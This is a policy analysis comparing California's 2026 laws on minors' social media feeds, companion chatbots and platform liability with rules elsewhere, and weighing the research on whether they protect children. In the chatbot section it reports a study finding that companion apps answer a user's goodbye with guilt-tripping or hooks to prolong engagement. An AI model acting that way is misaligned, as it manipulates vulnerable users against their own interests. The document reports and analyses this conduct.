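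Utah ordered platforms to turn off autoplay for minors in 2024, two years before AB 1709, but a judge blocked the law. Connecticut restricts, in general terms, design features that prolong minors' use. AB 1709 seems to be new in taking the personalized feed away from everyone under 16 and giving parents no way to restore it. On the day Newsom signed it, Steyer said "California won it first", according to Common Sense Media. Six weeks earlier he had said that New York was "setting a national standard", so his praise is better read as campaigning than as a ranking of the states' laws.

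### Banning accounts and banning features

Australia bars children under 16 from having accounts on the main social media platforms. AB 1709 lets them keep accounts but removes some of what the accounts contain. This difference matters most for how children can interact with other people.

Suppose two 14-year-old girls, one in Sydney and one in Fresno, both use Instagram and YouTube. Under Australia's account ban, the girl in Sydney must lose her Instagram account, along with her messages, posts and followers, but she can still watch YouTube without logging in, and videos can still autoplay. Under California's feature ban, the girl in Fresno can keep both accounts if the companies allow it, and she can post and send messages. She can't have autoplay or a personalized feed, even if she logs out. Australia's ban therefore restricts contact with other people more than California's does, though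 California's can be stricter about watching videos alone.

Closing an account also removes the protections attached to it, such as parental controls and filters for teenagers. EPIC considers AB 1709 "more constitutionally sound" than a ban on minors and more likely to keep them safe. The result depends on the companies, though, because AB 1709 lets them exclude everyone under 16 instead. In New York, if a parent refuses consent, the platform must still let the child use the service without the addictive feed, according to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026).

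Florida combines the two approaches. It bans accounts for children under 14, but only on heavily used platforms that have algorithms and at least one addictive feature. A company could avoid the Florida ban by removing those features, while in California it only has to remove them for users under 16.

### Social media rules in other states

The table compares California with the strictest rival on each point.

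| Point of comparison | California | Strictest rival | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age line | 16 for the feature ban; 18 for feeds without a parent's consent | Nebraska: 18 for any account without a parent's consent | Nebraska, though a court has blocked part of its law |
| What children lose | Personalized feeds and autoplay | Florida: the whole account under 14 | Florida |
| Whether a parent can lift the ban | No, under 16 | Florida: no, under 14 | California |
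| Age check | The device's age signal, then the SB 976 check | New York: methods that pass yearly accuracy tests | New York |
| Daily time limit | None in the package | Virginia: one hour under 16, unless a parent changes it | Virginia, but it can't enforce the limit against NetChoice's members |
| Private lawsuits | None over features; higher damages for negligence under AB 2 | Florida: up to $10,000 for a child whose account breaks the law | California for serious injuries |
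| Largest public penalty | $50,000 per affected child | Florida: $50,000 per violation | Roughly equal |
| In force in early December 2026 | Only the feed limits in SB 976 | Florida: the account ban | Florida |

Nebraska's law is stricter than California's for teenagers whose parents object to their having an account, but more lenient for those whose parents don't mind. A 17-year-old needs a parent's permission to join Instagram in Nebraska but not in California. A Nebraska parent can let a 15-year-old have the account and its personalized feed, which a California parent can't do. Nebraska's law also gives parents the right to monitor a child's activity and control the settings, according to the Age Verification Providers Association.

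If each affected child counts as one violation, a platform that negligently broke the rules for 1,000 children could owe up to $25 million under AB 1709. The maximum would be $7.5 million in Virginia, based on the law firm DLA Piper's (2026) figure of $7,500 per violation, and $5 million in New York, based on the trade publication Net Influencer's figure of $5,000.

### Accuracy of age checks

New York has the most demanding age checks. Platforms can rely only on methods that an accredited outside body tests and certifies every year. According to ZwillGen, a method may mistake at most 1% of children aged 8 to 13 for adults, with the limit rising to 15% for 17-year-olds. Platforms must also offer at least one method that doesn't require government identification, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026). California's proposed rules set no minimum accuracy, and they accept a device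 signal based on an unverified age.

Facial age estimation often mistakes 17-year-olds for adults, so it would have difficulty meeting New York's standard. Suppose again that two-thirds of its estimates fall within two years of the true age. To classify no more than 15% of people aged 17½ as adults, a platform would have to require an estimate of about 19½. It would then wrongly reject about a third of people aged 20½, who would need another way to prove their age.

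New York also defines more clearly which platforms its act covers. Both states cover services that offer an addictive feed as a "significant" part of what they do, but New York's rules set the threshold at 20% of the time monthly active users spend on the service. California sets no threshold, so a company with a small recommended section can't be sure whether AB 1709 applies.

### The app-store laws

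Texas and Utah require app stores to verify users' ages, link each minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent before certain downloads or purchases (Holland & Knight, 2026). Alabama was the fourth state to adopt this model, after Texas, Utah and Louisiana (Holland & Knight, 2026). Developers must tell the store about significant changes to an app so that the parent can consent again (Loeb & Loeb, 2026).

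Laws that require age verification and parental consent for app downloads are stricter than California's age signal. Under these laws, a 17-year-old may need permission to download even a calculator app. But once the parent agrees, the laws don't remove the app's feed or autoplay. California lets children download apps without a parent's permission and restricts what happens inside them.

A judge blocked the Texas act before it was due to start in January 2026, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the block in the spring. On 6 July, the Supreme Court refused to restore the block, so Texas can enforce the act during the appeal. Utah has moved the main start date of its act to May 2027, according to Inside Privacy (2026). As passed in 2025, Utah's act lets families sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which California's age-signal act doesn't.

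### Which state laws are in force

On 14 October 2026, the Eleventh Circuit ruled 3–0 for Florida, overturning the order against the state's account ban. The court found that the law would probably survive the free-speech challenge, according to White (2026) in *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*. The case now returns to the trial court in Tallahassee, so Florida could still lose.

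The next day the same court rejected a challenge to Georgia's law, which requires age checks for all users and parental consent for accounts under 16. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) shows that NetChoice lost mainly because it hadn't provided enough evidence about everything the law covered. A company could still bring a case about its own service with better evidence. Ohio's parental consent law also became enforceable after an appeals court ruled for the state in June, though Mayer Brown notes that NetChoice had asked for a rehearing.

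Virginia has done worse in court. In August the Fourth Circuit refused by 2–1 to let the state enforce its one-hour social media limit during its appeal, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* reports. At the hearing in late October, one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere", according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*. Virginia's limit is the strictest as written, but the state can't enforce it against NetChoice's members, which include Meta, YouTube and Reddit.

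### Rules for companion chatbots

California's claim to have the strictest laws is strongest for chatbots. New York's chatbot law was the first to take effect, in November 2025, and Washington passed a more detailed one in 2026.

| | California (SB 1119) | Washington (HB 2225) | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the main duties begin | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 5 November 2025 |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Periodically for children, with no fixed interval | At least every hour for minors | At least every three hours for all users |
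| Default time limits for minors | One hour per session, two hours a day | None | None |
| Memory off by default for minors | Yes, with an exception at 16 and 17 | No | No |
| Rules against emotional manipulation of minors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | No |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, over some duties | Yes, under the state's consumer law | No |

Washington's list of manipulative techniques resembles the one in Adam's Law. It includes simulated romance, excessive praise meant to create attachment, and attempts to make a child feel guilty about ending a conversation. The largest differences are California's time limits and audits, which Washington doesn't require.

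Washington's law will protect children sooner than California's. During the six-month gap in California's rules in 2027, 13-year-olds in Washington will have stronger legal protection from manipulative chatbots than those in California.

Oregon's 2026 law, SB 1546, is stricter than Adam's Law on compensation because an injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation, while a child suing under Adam's Law must prove an actual loss. Mayer Brown names Idaho, Oregon and Nebraska as other states that have passed or proposed age checks for chatbots. None of these states is known to have combined age checks with default time limits, memory controls and independent audits.

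Congress is considering a stricter bill, the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from using AI companions. California lets children use chatbots under supervision, unless the operator excludes them. Newsom feared that the bill he vetoed in 2025 might have a similar effect to the GUARD Act.

### Australia and other countries

Several national governments have chosen account bans, most of them after Australia.

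| Country | Age | Main measure | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16 | No accounts on covered platforms | In force since 10 December 2025 |
| Indonesia | 16 | No accounts on platforms the government rates high-risk | Phased in from March 2026 |
| France | 15 | No access to social media under a bill that the National Assembly approved in January 2026 | The government aimed to start in September 2026 |
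| Greece | 15 | No access to social media | Announced in April 2026, to start in January 2027 |
| Britain | 18 | Platforms must protect children from harmful content, including in recommended feeds | In force since July 2025; the government consulted in 2026 on an under-16 ban |

Until July, AB 1709 was modeled on Australia's age limit for social media, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee said the bill was "following the lead of Australia". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described Australia's rule as the first national age limit on social media and noted that platforms had ended 4.7 million accounts. The rule covers services including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X, YouTube and Reddit, and parents can't consent to an exception.

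Australia's maximum fine is A$49.5 million, somewhat over US$30 million. California's maximum for negligence would exceed that if a violation affected 1,500 children. British regulators can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, which for Meta would be about $20 billion at its 2025 revenue. California could reach that sum only if Meta knowingly violated AB 1709 and the violation affected about 400,000 children.

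Britain also regulates feeds differently. Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, a platform can still recommend videos to a 14-year-old based on what she has watched, but it must keep harmful material out of those recommendations. AB 1709 bans recommendations based on her viewing history, whatever the videos are about. A feed of football clips based on her history would be legal in Britain but illegal in California, while a popular dieting video that the app showed to everyone might be legal in California but illegal in Britain.

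European Union law restricts what France, Greece and other member states can impose on the largest platforms, because it gives the European Commission much of the power to supervise them. California doesn't face this restriction. France passed a law in 2023 that required parental consent for children under 15, but it never took effect because it conflicted with EU rules.

### Whether the rules will spread across the country

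The bills' authors hope to set standards for the rest of the country, according to California Courts Newsroom's *California passes bills relating to child use of social media platforms, chatbots* (2026). That could happen if other states copied the laws or if companies also followed them outside California.

Earlier California laws suggest that companies extend a rule nationwide when doing so costs little. Since 2004 the state has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy, and sites across the country posted one because writing a separate policy for one state made little sense. Companies responded less uniformly to the California Consumer Privacy Act. Microsoft said in 2019 that it would give the act's main rights to customers throughout the United States, but many companies offered the right to stop the sale of personal data only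 to Californians.

Companies can also treat users differently by state when a rule is costly. In 2025 Apple planned to ask people opening new accounts in Texas, but not everywhere else, to confirm their age because of that state's app-store law. The small social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi that year rather than check all their ages.

The age signal is the requirement most likely to spread beyond California. Apple and Google can build it once for all their devices, and Inside Privacy reports that Colorado has followed California's approach of regulating operating systems. Many chatbot safeguards will probably spread too, because a company that improves how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers in California would struggle to justify withholding the improvement in Nevada. The two-hour limit and the memory rule are less likely to spread, since they make the product less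 useful and no other state is known to require them.

Meta, Google and TikTok are unlikely to remove personalized feeds nationwide unless they have to. The feeds are central to their business, and the companies are suing to keep them even in California. Separate versions for different states will become a little less attractive in late January, when the companies will also need a non-personalized feed in New York for minors whose parents haven't consented. The two states have more than a sixth of the US population. A company could use the same non-personalized feed in both, but a 15-year-old in New York could still get the personalized one with a parent's permission.

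## Evidence on whether the laws will protect children

Most of the 13 laws take effect in 2027, so nobody has measured their results. The best available evidence comes from experiments with similar changes, mostly on adults, and from Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which began in December 2025. Removing ranked feeds and autoplay would probably reduce the time children spend on apps, but it is less certain that this would improve their mental health.

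Each of these laws can help a child only if companies comply, the child's use changes, and that change reduces harm.

| Law | What companies would do | What would change for children | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1709 | Identify users under 16 and remove ranked feeds and autoplay | Less time on apps and fewer harmful recommendations | Experiments on adults; Australia's experience with age checks |
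| SB 1119 | Limit time, memory and simulated affection | Shorter chats and less dependence | One four-week trial on adults; surveys of young people |
| AB 2 | Redesign products to avoid damages | Safer products | Earlier lawsuits in this and other industries |

### What people do without a ranked feed

The closest test of AB 1709's main rule took place in late 2020, when academics working with Meta gave some adult users of Facebook and Instagram a feed with the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and political behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 20,000 users of each platform over three months. People with the chronological feed spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook, and about a tenth less on Instagram, than people who kept the ranked feed.

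People who lost the ranked feed on Instagram spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. A 15-year-old in California would have less reason to switch, because AB 1709 applies to those platforms too. The chronological feed also contained more material from untrustworthy sources. The experiment measured political attitudes, so it can't show whether anyone felt better.

There is much less evidence on autoplay. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner, Ulloa, Sahni and colleagues (2025) had some of 76 Netflix users turn autoplay off, and those users watched about 20 minutes less a day. Netflix episodes are long, and the pause between them is a natural place to stop, so the effect could differ for 20-second clips.

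Adam's Law turns off chatbots' push notifications by default. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev, Jagannathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of something similar on 237 smartphone users in India. People who received their notifications in three batches a day were less stressed after two weeks. Those who received none became more anxious about what they were missing.

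### How large the effects on mental health are

Researchers often report effects on wellbeing in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread. If 100 people were ranked by wellbeing, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move the person in the middle past about four others, and an effect of 0.5 would move her past about 19.

Two of the largest experiments paid American adults to leave a platform: Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues' *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) and Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). Trials on younger people are far smaller. In *Limiting social media use decreases depression, anxiety, and fear of missing out in youth with emotional distress*, Davis and Goldfield (2025) tested a daily limit on social media use. In *Screen Media Use and Mental Health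 of Children and Adolescents*, Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) had whole families in Denmark give up most of their screens.

| Experiment | Participants | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | About 2,700 Facebook users recruited | No Facebook for four weeks | Wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | About 35,000 users of Facebook or Instagram | No Facebook or no Instagram for six weeks | Emotional state improved by 0.06 (Facebook) or 0.04 (Instagram) |
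| Davis and Goldfield | 220 people aged 17 to 25 with signs of distress | One hour of social media a day for three weeks | Less depression and anxiety |
| Schmidt-Persson and colleagues | 181 children and teenagers in 89 families | At most three hours of leisure screen time a week for two weeks | Psychological difficulties fell by 0.53 |

The Danish result is by far the largest and the only one in the table for children, but it is weak evidence about the effects of AB 1709. The families gave up nearly all leisure screen use, including television, and the parents who rated their children's behavior knew which group they were in. The Instagram result may be more relevant than its size suggests, because most of it came from women under 25, the group in that study closest to teenage girls.

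AB 1709 is a smaller change than quitting social media. If the benefit were proportional to the time saved, cutting an adult's Facebook use by a fifth would improve their emotional state by about 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small for most studies to detect. The effect on a 14-year-old could be larger, because teenagers may be more sensitive than adults and a minute in a ranked feed may do more harm than a minute spent messaging a friend. No large published experiment has taken ranked feeds away from people under 16 and measured their mental health.

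### The dispute over teenagers

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s, especially among girls. Some of the best causal evidence for this view comes from Facebook's gradual expansion across American colleges in its early years. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared colleges that had Facebook with those that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because students compared themselves unfavorably with others.

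That finding supports Haidt's general claim more than it supports AB 1709. When Facebook reached those colleges, it had no autoplaying videos and had not yet introduced its News Feed, which came in September 2006. If comparison with classmates caused the harm, a chronological feed of their photographs could cause it too.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is among Haidt's leading critics. In a 2024 review of his book for *Nature*, she argued that the research doesn't show that social media caused the increase in mental illness, and that young people who already have problems may use it more. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in wellbeing. Haidt and the psychologist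 Jean Twenge replied that such averages mix girls with boys and social media with television, which hides a stronger link for girls who use social media heavily.

Newer studies haven't settled the matter. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 365 Australians, mostly aged 10 to 15, just before the ban. Those who had started using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, but age at first use explained only about 5% of the differences in anxiety. Participants were also surveyed only once, so the study can't show that early use caused the symptoms. Parents who allow social media at eight may differ in other ways from parents who wait until 13.

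*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, an Australian cohort study, notes that several reviews found weak or inconsistent links and that many of the underlying studies were poor. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, conclude that risk depends more on a teenager's vulnerability and on harmful or amplified content than on screen time itself. On that view, AB 1709 takes a better approach than a time limit would, because it changes how the app selects content.

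Haidt has a good explanation for the small effects in experiments. Someone who quits social media alone loses touch with friends who stay, so the experiments may understate what would happen if everyone quit together. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found signs of this among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. The average student wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at the college to leave. Unlike experiments on individuals, a law can make a whole age group change at once.

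### Australia's first year

Australia is the first large test of such a law. Its government had cited a study in which about 70% of social media users aged 10 to 15 had seen harmful content, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal.

Companies' counts of removed accounts don't show how many children lost accounts, because they can include several from one child and accounts that nobody used. Meta says it removed more than 1.5 million Facebook and Instagram accounts in Australia between December 2025 and November 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16 accounts*). An earlier count for all the platforms was 4.7 million, but Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, and many of them never had an account.

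Surveys of children are better evidence. The largest is in *Early days, early insights* (2026) by eSafety, the government agency that enforces the ban. It compares 803 children's answers from just before the ban with their answers about three months into it. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a University of Newcastle study over a similar period. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a later study by two other universities. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports figures from Pureprofile, a commercial research firm.

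| Who collected the figures | Participants | Result after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| eSafety | 803 children aged 10 to 15 | 42.1% had an account on a covered platform, down from 52.4%; 81.5% used one, down from 85.9% |
| University of Newcastle | 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 | More than 85% of those under 16 still used covered platforms |
| Pureprofile | Children under 16 | 78% still used social media |
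| James Cook and Deakin universities | 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 | 105 had kept or created an account; 57 had lost one |

The fall that eSafety measured would mean roughly 200,000 fewer children with accounts across the country, far below the number of accounts removed. Three months after the ban, about seven in ten of the children who had an account before it still had at least one.

Most of them hadn't needed technical skill. Half of those with an account told eSafety that a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Some said their account already listed an age of 16 or over (37%) or that an age check had got their age wrong (18%). Only 11% had help from a parent, and 7% used a VPN, software that can make a user appear to be in another country. In the Newcastle study, between 9% and 29% of adolescents used someone else's account, depending on the platform.

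Before Australia's ban, 35% of the social media users in Bilston and colleagues' survey planned to get around it and keep using an account. Another 34% planned to keep using social media without an account, which the law allows.

California may do better on the most common failure, which is that platforms never ask a user's age, because AB 1709 requires them to establish it before they provide a ranked feed. The check would still fail if the phone had a false age recorded. Californian children will also have less reason to evade the law if platforms let them keep their accounts and friends.

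Some Australian children did change what they used. The share who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and online gaming became more frequent. Use of Pinterest, which eSafety hadn't listed as covered, grew from 16.6% to 21.8%. Use of AI chatbots didn't change significantly. The increases may be partly seasonal, because the first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second took place during the school year.

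Sleep, self-esteem, distress and general wellbeing stayed the same in eSafety's survey. This result is weak evidence that the ban can't work, because so few children lost access. If losing every account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, and 13% of children lost them all, the average gain would be about 0.01 standard deviations. A survey of 803 children couldn't detect that, and it couldn't easily detect a small average harm either.

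The Newcastle study, unlike eSafety's, included older teenagers whom the ban doesn't cover. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16. The ban may have prevented an increase among the younger group, though teenagers tend to use social media more as they get older anyway.

There are early signs of the group effect that Haidt predicts. The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer agreed that children without it were missing out. Publicity about the law could have caused these changes as easily as children losing their accounts.

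Later results could look different. Smalley reports that eSafety is investigating whether Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat are complying, and that it plans another round of surveys for November and December 2026. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to survey adolescents four times to look for changes in mental health. But the teenagers surveyed in July 2026 reported about as much daily use as a different group had in February 2024, so time alone had not reduced use by then.

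### Chatbots and loneliness

The main experiment on chatbots and loneliness involved only adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a study in which Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

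People who used the chatbot most were lonelier, depended on it more and spent less time with other people. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have chatted longer, though many accounts present this result as proof that heavy use causes loneliness. The effects of what the researchers did assign at random were smaller and more mixed. For example, people told to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who could choose their topics. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how they would have felt without it.

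Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though again the loneliness could have come first. About 93% of young people had at least one strong friendship in person.

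The Common Sense Media survey that Wiener cites, in which nearly a third of teenagers found AI companions at least as satisfying as friends, has the same limitation. It measures how much teenagers value these conversations, but does not show whether the conversations replace friends or help shy teenagers through a bad week.

Research on adolescents gives some support to the rules on simulated relationships. *"I am here for you"* (Kim et al., 2025) showed 284 young people aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot conversation. Most preferred the chatbot that talked like a friend over the one that was open about its limits. Those who preferred the friend-like chatbot tended to have weaker relationships with family and peers, and more stress. The children most drawn to such chatbots may therefore be the ones with the fewest people to turn to. The study didn't follow the participants to see whether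 such chatbots helped or harmed them.

The evidence is stronger on one behavior in Adam's Law, discouraging users from taking breaks. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that popular companion apps often responded to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or by using a hook, such as hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments on adults, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Banning them should shorten some conversations, whether or not it reduces loneliness.

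### Whether time limits work

No known published trial has tested break reminders, or the one-hour and two-hour limits in Adam's Law, on children who use chatbots. Research on other technology suggests that the effect of the limits will depend on who can override them.

In 2023, TikTok set a default limit for teenagers of 60 minutes a day, which they could extend by entering a passcode. Its own test found that average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to court documents that NPR reported in 2024. In the same documents, a TikTok executive described videos that urged users to take a break as "not altogether effective".

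Limits that people choose for themselves work better. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave adults a tool to restrict their own phone use, and the adults cut their time on the most tempting apps by about 16% over 12 weeks. The young people in Davis and Goldfield's trial had also agreed to cut down, unlike a 15-year-old whose chatbot stops at 8 p.m.

China's limits on video games are a closer comparison because the state imposed them. In 2019, China restricted children to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play fell, although their data didn't separate children from adults (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023).

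Adam's Law has an advantage over TikTok's limit because only a parent can change the default. But a teenager can still switch to another company's chatbot or use an account that lists an adult's age. Amy Orben and the epidemiologist Dan Lewer have planned a trial of about 4,000 pupils in Bradford, England, that would limit social media to an hour a day and block it at night. The trial doesn't cover chatbots, but its results should help California judge time limits in general.

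### Whether lawsuits change products

James Steyer of Common Sense Media told Wiener that this is "Big Tech's Big Tobacco moment". Litigation did help to reduce smoking. After the tobacco companies settled with the states in 1998, they raised prices by about 45 cents a pack, stopped advertising with cartoon characters and billboards, and paid for campaigns against smoking. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. But cigarettes remained as addictive as before. Much of the benefit came from less marketing and from higher prices, which don't apply to free apps.

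Lawsuits have changed some online products. Snap removed its Speed Filter in June 2021, weeks after the Ninth Circuit allowed bereaved parents to sue over it. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week after the Raines sued in August 2025, when it was also under pressure from lawmakers and the press. The clearest example is the changes Meta accepted in its August settlement, but governments brought that suit, while AB 2 depends on private claims.

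A company loses little money by dropping a minor feature such as a speed filter. But a ranked feed earns most of a platform's money, so the expected damages would have to be much larger to make the company drop it.

Economists also disagree about how much liability improves safety. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued that it adds little for widely sold products, because regulation and the fear of losing customers already push companies toward safety. Their argument is weaker for social media, because few rules governed the design of feeds until recently and a parent can't easily see a feed's faults before her child uses it.

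Liability can also make companies stop offering a product or service. Cessna stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986, blaming the cost of lawsuits, and started again after Congress limited claims over old aircraft in 1994. Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video chats, closed in 2023 after settling a suit by a woman it had matched with a sexual predator when she was 11. Closing Omegle probably protected children, but closing a service that many teenagers use safely would be harder to defend.

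Ted Lempert, a former Assembly member who leads Children Now, told Wiener that the momentum behind the laws came from "high-profile, really horrific events". That is a good explanation of why legislators acted in 2026, but rare tragedies are a poor guide to what the laws will do for most children. They also make success hard to measure, because no one can record the deaths a law prevents.

### Teenagers who could lose support

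EFF warned that AB 1709 could cut teenagers off from "essential information and experiences", according to CalMatters. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health*, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends, and 52% said it made them feel they had people who could support them through tough times. About half thought it mostly harmed people their age, but only 14% said it mostly harmed them personally.

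Australia's ban gives some idea of how many children would feel a loss. Before the ban, 44% of the children in eSafety's survey expected it to affect them badly. Three months later, 20% said it had, while 12% reported a benefit and 65% no effect. The complaints were mostly about losing contact with other people. Some children missed group chats about sports or homework. Before the ban, one teenager had worried about swapping shifts at work, because the staff arranged swaps on Snapchat. If platforms enforced the ban better, both the losses and the benefits would probably grow.

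Californian teenagers would keep those chats under AB 1709 unless the platform excluded everyone under 16. The feature ban poses a greater risk to isolated teenagers who depend on recommendations to find people like themselves.

Some teenagers could lose help from chatbots too. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) reports that about 13% of 1,058 surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for such advice. Of those, 93% said it was helpful. Their ratings don't prove the advice was good, and chatbots have handled long conversations about suicide badly. But if operators respond to Adam's Law by excluding minors, a teenager with no therapist might have no other source of advice.

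Restrictions can also make children's social media use harder for parents to see. Among Australian children who used social media, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23% to 33% after the ban. The change appeared only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12. eSafety doesn't establish why, but some parents may have assumed that the ban worked. Californian parents could likewise assume that their children are protected when a phone is sending the wrong age.
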